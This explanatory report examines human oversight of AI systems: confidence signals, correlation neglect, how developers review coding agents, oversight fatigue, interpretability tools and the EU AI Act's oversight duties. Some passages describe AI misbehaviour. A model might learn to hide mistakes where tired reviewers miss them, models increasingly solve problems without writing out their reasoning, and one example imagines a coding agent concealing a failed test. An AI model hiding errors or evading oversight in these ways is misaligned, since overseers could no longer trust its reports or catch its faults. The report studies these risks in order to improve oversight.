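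Routers need a sign that the model is wrong, but the model's confidence is a weak one. If we pick one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet at random, the right one has the higher stated confidence about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement among the human raters is an even weaker sign of whether they are right, at 64%. On 39 unsafe robot tasks that people judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer every time the researchers asked, so a router that relied on consistency had no basis for switching. Three routers all missed the same 59% or so of human corrections in the tasks on robots, deception and suspicious agents, but jointly missed only 3–4% in the other tasks.

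How well an agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones also determines how much human review it needs. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 audits of patient records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and its confidence, and an oversight rule determined which verdicts went to a clinician. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach 76% accuracy, GPT-5.4 needed human review for 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 for 29.6%, and almost a quarter of the results could still be wrong. A hospital that compared only the agents' accuracy would miss that GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review.

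### Counting the same evidence twice

A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues linked the success of human-AI pairs to whether the person or the AI is more accurate alone. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue that success also depends on how much of the AI's evidence the person already has, and on whether the person allows for that overlap.

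Suppose a reviewer thinks an answer is right because it follows the standard textbook derivation, and an AI agrees for the same reason. Its agreement gives her no new evidence. If she becomes more confident anyway, she has counted the derivation twice, an error economists call correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes it as mistaking agreement between two sources for independent confirmation.

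Kong and colleagues describe a person who chooses between two answers, such as "safe" and "unsafe", by the sign of

ℓ_H + β · ℓ_A

- ℓ_H measures how strongly the person's own evidence favours one answer over the other.
- ℓ_A measures the same for the AI's evidence.
- β is the person's trust in the AI, where 1 means that she takes its evidence at full strength.

If the person and the AI have no clues in common, a trust of 1 makes this sum the best way to combine what they know. The overlap, λ, is the fraction of the AI's clues that the person already has.

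In a worked example, a reviewer has ten equally informative clues and is right 80% of the time by herself. The AI has four clues of the same quality, and she trusts it fully.

| Clues they share | Accuracy if she counts every clue once | Accuracy if she counts shared clues twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 2 | 82% | 81% |
| 4 | 80% | 79% |

In the last row, six clues have a weight of 1 and four have a weight of 2. In this model, weighted clues are worth as much as (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) equally weighted clues, so her ten clues are now worth 14² / 22, or about 8.9. The loss comes from the uneven weights, which give chance errors in the shared clues more influence on her decision.

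According to Kong and colleagues' formula, help can make such a person less accurate only when λ, the share of the AI's clues that she already has, is greater than 1 − β/2, where β is her trust in the AI. This threshold is half of the clues with full trust and three-quarters with a trust of 0.5. The AI must also be weak enough that its new clues do not make up for the double counting. Some distrust can therefore protect people from this mistake, although it also makes them waste good advice. A slightly better AI can do more harm than a worse one. If the AI in the example had only one clue, and the reviewer already knew it, her evidence would be worth 9.3 clues instead of 8.9.

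Shi and colleagues' raters may have caught fewer errors with help because they counted the same clue twice. The trader's insider tip may have made its report look suspicious to both the raters and Sonnet. If raters then read about this suspicion again in Sonnet's reasons, they could have given it more weight than their own observation that the report admitted to the tip. But the raters may also have deferred to Sonnet. The study did not measure which clues people and models shared, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

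Kong and colleagues' data do not support the extreme version of their theory. In their experiment, online workers answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then after seeing an AI's response. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama-3.1-8b, a smaller model, and the workers did not ignore it completely. Their main mistake was giving the AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved. With GPT-4o they were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the model alone. With Llama, the difference between workers and model was too small to distinguish from chance.

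Workers in one experiment gave a good model too little weight, while raters in another adopted many of a model's mistakes. People could correct both habits if they knew how reliable the model was, but they may not learn this from using it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions with an AI. For some, the AI had argued for the right answer in every earlier conversation, and for others it had always argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable AI persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers treated the two AIs as equally persuasive. Five conversations are few, but more might not help someone who never finds out which answers were right.

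### How developers oversee coding agents

Software developers get some feedback because they can run an agent's code and see whether it works. They are also among the people who use agents most. Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them also at Microsoft, in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026).

The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started work. They wrote standing instructions, listed files the agent must never delete and limited what it could do without permission. Many then drafted a plan with the agent and divided the work into small pieces they could test separately. One had learned not to "go completely hands-off", because agents forgot earlier technical decisions and later made inconsistent ones.

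Few developers watched an agent while it worked, and most never chose to read its reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly. Developers did notice indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent partway through often failed, and one participant found it easier to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

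Most oversight came after the agent had finished. Developers found its code harder to review than their own because they had not written it and there was so much of it. When they asked for a correction, they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else. One participant who worked on a larger system still insisted on reading and approving every line. Many others took shortcuts:

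- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations or its summary of changes.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject. One developer released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier.

Each shortcut saves time but misses some kinds of error. Tests catch only the faults someone thought to test for, and an agent that misunderstood the task may write tests with the same misunderstanding. One developer gave two agents the same task and felt more confident if they agreed. Agreement is useful if the agents make different mistakes, but Shi and colleagues found that Sonnet's mistakes overlapped more with Gemini's than with people's. Treating two such models as independent ignores the correlation between their mistakes.

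Dhanorkar and colleagues present these habits as reasonable ways to cope with more material than anyone can read. The interviews cannot measure how many errors the developers missed, and they describe experienced people at well-funded companies who gave agents short tasks. Someone who leaves an agent to work for hours has more to review afterwards, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

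### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents make people worse at overseeing them. Users have to judge whether each of the agent's steps is safe while pursuing their own goal. Many agents repeatedly ask for permission to continue, and people start to approve these requests without reading them. The more the agent does, the less practice its user gets and the less they know about the state of the work. If the agent fails, the user is poorly prepared to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

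Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem could reinforce itself. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate models. If tired users approve confident plans that are easy to skim, training can lead the model to produce more of them, which makes careless approval more likely. A model that learned which failures people overlook could also hide its mistakes among them.

Each step of this argument is plausible, but the paper presents the full loop only as a possibility. Some of its evidence comes from developers' accounts, including the interviews that Passi also worked on. Other evidence concerns different activities, such as essay writing, where an experiment found weaker brain connectivity in people who used a language model. The lower detection rate among Polish endoscopists after AI arrived fits the argument, though AI may not have caused it.

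The paper's proposals fall into six groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Useful friction | The user records a decision before seeing the agent's, or must verify facts before a risky step |
| Better use of attention | The agent acts freely within set limits, and the user reviews related changes together |
| Monitoring | The organisation tracks review times and plants known errors to see whether people catch them |
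| Training | Staff regularly do the work without AI and learn to notice when their attention is fading |
| Workload | Staff take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long jobs |
| Roles | Reviewers know the subject and do not benefit from approving the result |

Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to combine these measures, but they did not test them. Some may not work. Cognitive forcing, the first example in the table, did not make doctors more accurate when they classified heartbeats with a failing model. Planted errors look more promising because the organisation knows the right answers, so it could measure how many of the errors people catch. Telling people their results would also give them the feedback that Jones and colleagues' participants needed. People might still miss real errors that look different from the planted ones. Monitoring reviewers is also workplace surveillance,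 as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and staff may learn to satisfy the measure instead of checking carefully.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that users will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people documents to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. The second objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They reply that these help only people with the attention and skill to use them, and that explanations can mislead. The third is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has shown this, and that training on human preferences depends on the same judgement that agents may be weakening.

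The first reply is the least certain of the three. An organisation could test whether people adapt or get worse by measuring how many planted errors the same people catch over several months.

### Reading what a model does not write down

Agents usually write out some of their reasoning, which overseers can check along with the result. This works only if the model writes out the important parts. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this worries Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has similarly reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

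The team's main aim used to be to fully explain how a neural network works, by dividing it into parts that people can understand and describing how these parts together produce its behaviour. Full success would have made a language model comprehensible in much the same way as the pneumonia model whose graphs doctors could read. A full explanation has proved difficult, and in December 2026 Lindsey wrote that the team now concentrates on work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes detecting bad intentions that a model does not write down and finding out why a model misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change by December 2025, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

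One way to check a model's answer is to translate its internal activity into words. For example, a model asked which currency people use in the country whose capital is Oslo might represent "Norway" internally before it answers "krone", without writing "Norway". Anthropic's Jacobian lens reads out such concepts. A network processes text in layers, and the lens estimates how small changes in a middle layer's activity would affect later activity. It averages these estimates over many texts and uses the result to turn the layer's activity into a list of likely words.

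Some pieces of text give very noisy estimates that distort the average. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe a version that sorts the activity into groups, makes a separate estimate for each and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it revealed the model's intermediate steps more reliably than the original. They present this as an early result.

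Lindsey argues that as models write out less of their reasoning, it becomes more urgent to improve, test and use tools that inspect their internal activity directly. Such tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence against misbehaviour. Even the improved lens needs a filter to remove spurious words, and like LIME's explanations, these translations can sound sensible and still be wrong. An overseer can sometimes check them. For example, if a readout suggests that a coding agent is hiding a failed test, a developer can run the test again. A readout that shows nothing suspicious is harder to check, because the agent may have done nothing wrong or the tool may have missed a problem.

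## The human oversight rule in the EU AI Act

The developers who supervised coding agents chose how closely to check the work. Organisations will have less choice when they use a system classed as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, overrule it and stop it. The Act does not specify how many of the system's errors they must catch.

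### Duties for providers and deployers

A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can have a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, welfare decisions or remote facial identification. It can also be an AI product that needs an outside safety assessment under one of the product laws listed in Annex I, such as the law on medical devices.

The duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it in its work. For a model that flags bleeding in the brain, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

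Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it throughout its life. The system must cope with faults and resist attacks, including inputs designed to make it err. The article sets no figures, but the provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

Article 13 covers comprehensibility, requiring that deployers be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change the system's accuracy and, when appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. A vendor that knows its model does worse on older scanners must therefore tell hospitals, but it can't warn them about a shortcut it hasn't found.

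An opaque model can comply with Article 13 if deployers can interpret its output, because the instructions for use have to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". Rudin has proposed a much stricter rule that would ban opaque models wherever an interpretable one performs equally well.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

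Article 26 requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system endangers people even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

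### The five abilities

Article 14 lists five things overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". It does not divide each of them between provider and deployer, so the last two columns of the table only illustrate how a vendor and a hospital might share the work.

| Overseers must be able to | The vendor might supply | The hospital might add |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Error rates for each type of scanner | Regular comparison with later diagnoses |
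| Stay aware of automation bias | A screen that hides the model's answer at first | Training, and enough time for each scan |
| Interpret the output correctly | An account of what a score of 0.8 means | Practice on local scans |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output | A control that changes a patient's priority | Permission to use it without asking a superior |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | A stop button that returns scans to the normal queue | Enough staff to read that queue |

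The wording on automation bias is a weak requirement, because a person can be aware of a bias and still have it. Doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on language models still did worse when some of the advice was wrong, and most participants who classified heartbeats with a failing model did not notice the failure. Article 14 also mentions only over-reliance, but the recruiters and bankers in the European experiment mostly ignored their model.

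*Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) criticises how the Act divides the work of oversight between providers and deployers. The provider identifies the oversight measures, but the deployer knows where and on whom it will use the system. A vendor might design its warnings for radiologists who have three minutes per scan, when those on the night shift have only one. Providers must monitor their systems after sale and can learn of such problems then, but nothing in the Act requires providers and deployers to work out the measures together before first use. The paper recommends that they do so anyway.

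They also object that Article 14 stresses technical tools such as interfaces and does not explicitly mention organisational measures. This could leave too much to the individual overseer, whom they call "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain". Article 26 partly addresses this objection, because a hospital that gives its radiologist no time to check the model is arguably failing to provide the necessary support it requires.

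### Postponed dates and unfinished standards

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. It also weakened a general duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures that support their staff's learning about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough. The duty to choose competent and trained overseers remains.

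The final text in EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, gives these dates:

| Systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Sensitive uses in Annex III, such as hiring and welfare | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The duties apply to other systems put on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model. A private employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in 2026 and use it unchanged for years without having to meet Article 14.

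Harmonised standards turn the Act's general wording into technical specifications, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Providers do not have to follow them, but authorities presume that a provider who follows a standard complies with the duties it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the first finished standard, which is for providers' quality management. The standard took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how a provider organises and documents its work, but does not specify how people should oversee a system.

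The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, the German standards institute, published it as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) in August and took comments until 7 October. The draft distinguishes between reviewing outputs afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. It also has sections on overloaded overseers and on systems too fast for anyone to intervene in real time. Another section covers testing for automation bias, whereas Article 14 mentions only awareness of it.

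The standard could arrive quickly because CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows AI standards to skip the final vote if the consultation goes well. CEN and CENELEC would then address the comments only in the next version, so the first could contain faults that reviewers had already pointed out. Until the standards are ready, providers can use interim advice such as the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

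### When a score counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already gives rights to people affected by automated decisions. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice settled what counts as such a decision and what explanation the affected person can demand.

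In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would have no one to ask about the score, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

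An organisation therefore cannot escape the restriction just by having an employee approve what the score suggests. Corrêa and colleagues take the ruling to mean that human involvement must be significant and able to change the outcome. But the Court did not say how often people must depart from a score, and a low override rate does not show whether they review cases carefully. A loan officer who agrees with the score 95% of the time may have studied every file and found the score accurate, or may not have opened a single file. A bank could check by having officers decide some cases before they see the score, or by planting a few wrong scores.

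In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. It might be enough to tell the customer how different personal data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because few people could understand it. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must disclose the information to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

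Suppose a company refuses a customer with two late payments and explains that the score would have been high enough with one. The customer can check the record and dispute any payment wrongly marked as late. The explanation does not show whether late payments deserve so much weight, or whether the customer's postcode also lowered the score. The explanation must also match how the model reached the score, so a post-hoc explanation that named the wrong factors would presumably fail the Court's test.

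Article 86 of the AI Act goes further than the GDPR because it also covers decisions that a person makes using a system's output. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that people consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. A job applicant rejected by a recruiter who used an AI ranking could therefore ask for an explanation. The right covers only some of the uses listed in Annex III, so it would not normally help a patient whose scan a medical device had misread. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, had called for the right. Its paper *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations must be good enough for people to challenge a decision effectively.

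It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The Digital Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which, as written, has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk will not apply until December 2027.

### Two reviewers for a face match

The Act's most specific oversight requirement applies to remote biometric identification, such as a railway station camera that compares passers-by with photographs of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If EU or national lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, they can lift it for police, border, migration and asylum authorities. These authorities are among the most likely users of such systems, so the exemption could remove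 much of the protection.

How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If each reviewer wrongly confirms a share p of the system's false matches, the share that both confirm is

p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two reviewers' errors. It is 0 if a mistake by one reviewer makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely, and 1 if they always make the same mistakes. The table assumes that each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones.

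| Correlation | False matches confirmed by both, per 1,000 | Correct matches rejected by at least one, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 190 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 145 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 |

With a single reviewer, the figures would be 200 and 100. An independent second reviewer prevents four in five of the remaining false identifications but also rejects more correct ones. If the second reviewer always makes the same errors as the first, the second review adds cost without changing the results.

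The two reviewers' errors are likely to be somewhat correlated, because both reviewers look at the same two photographs and know that the system has proposed a match. The system chose one of the photographs from its database because the faces look alike, so the false matches that reach the reviewers are unusually hard to spot. The Act requires the reviewers to verify the match separately, but does not specify whether the second may know what the first decided. The draft standard has sections on reviewers' independence and competence.

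Human overseers' competence matters as much as their independence. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake* (2026) reports a University of Colorado study in which nearly 4,000 people took a standard face recognition test and varied widely in ability. The researchers also compared people's judgements of how similar faces looked with those of six commercial and open-source systems. The systems agreed most with the highest scorers. For some systems, agreement also depended on whether the faces were Black or white.

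David Dobolyi, who led the study, said that an average person may be no better than a given model, and that organisations should measure how good their reviewers are. For example, using invented error rates, two independent reviewers who each confirm 40% of false matches would both confirm 16% of them, while a single reviewer with a 5% error rate would confirm fewer. The training and authority that the Act requires do not guarantee that a reviewer can tell two similar faces apart.

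However, choosing the best recognisers as reviewers could make their errors more correlated with the system's. They may agree with the algorithms because both are usually right, but the same lookalikes may also mislead both. A deployer could test for this by giving reviewers false matches that the system had proposed and counting how many they reject.

### Proof before use

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, criticizes the idea behind such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight most of them require. He also argues that the policies make flawed tools seem acceptable, because a person will supposedly catch the mistakes. When a tool causes harm, the policies shift blame from the officials who bought it and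 the company that built it to front-line staff who had little chance of preventing the harm.

A fatal accident in Arizona in 2018 shows how human oversight can fail. According to an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, a self-driving test car had been in control for just under 20 minutes when it alerted its operator, 0.2 seconds before it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg. The operator had stopped paying attention to the road. Prosecutors charged her but not Uber, which was testing the car. She was at fault, but Uber had designed a job in which one person had to stay alert for long periods with almost nothing to do.

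Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, before adopting it. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it. Under this process, Amsterdam's elected council would have reviewed Smart Check at the start, instead of after years of work.

His claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too general. Allegheny's call screeners corrected many wrong scores, and Sweden's radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it. But his proposal does not depend on that claim, because if oversight works in some settings and fails in others, an agency needs evidence from its own setting before relying on oversight.

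The legal scholar Johann Laux also expects overseers to fail. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), he proposes designing institutions to limit the damage, for example by having several people decide together and requiring them to justify their decisions.

The Parliament Magazine article, written while the Act was still a draft, proposes that the assessment of a high-risk system before it reaches the market should include randomised trials of whether people use its good advice and reject its bad advice. It also argues that nobody should use a system in its current form if it has biases that overseers cannot prevent. The article cites an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

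For the model that flags bleeding, a vendor could randomly assign radiologists to read the same scans with or without it. The trial would need enough scans that the model gets wrong. If it misreads one scan in 20, a sample of 800 would contain only about 40 errors, so the vendor might have to add more.

Mandatory trials would have drawbacks. For most uses in Annex III, providers assess their own systems, so the company that wants to sell the system would also run the trial. Good results from rested radiologists at one hospital might not hold for a busy night shift at another. Small providers might struggle to pay for trials, although a simple test with planted errors would cost far less than a study like the Swedish one. Deployers could repeat such a test with their own staff, which would cover conditions the provider cannot foresee.

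Some arguments also support the rule as it stands. Corrêa and colleagues accept that oversight often fails but still consider it a crucial part of AI governance. A person can notice circumstances that the system ignores, such as a bereavement behind an employee's missed deadlines. Courts can also hold people and organisations liable for harm, but not an AI system. The accident in Arizona shows the limit of this second argument, because liability deters only those who could have acted differently.

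Article 14 also applies alongside the duties on accuracy and transparency, so the overseer is not the only safeguard. The article's guarantees are useful even if overseers miss many errors. The right to override lets overseers act on the errors they do notice, and a stop function lets a hospital quickly withdraw a model that has begun to fail.

The Act's wording also allows for the tests its critics want. It requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, and a provider would find it hard to show compliance without evidence that they can. Such evidence could become routine if the final standard on human oversight requires providers to measure how often overseers accept wrong outputs. If the standard requires only a warning about automation bias, many providers will probably do no more than that.
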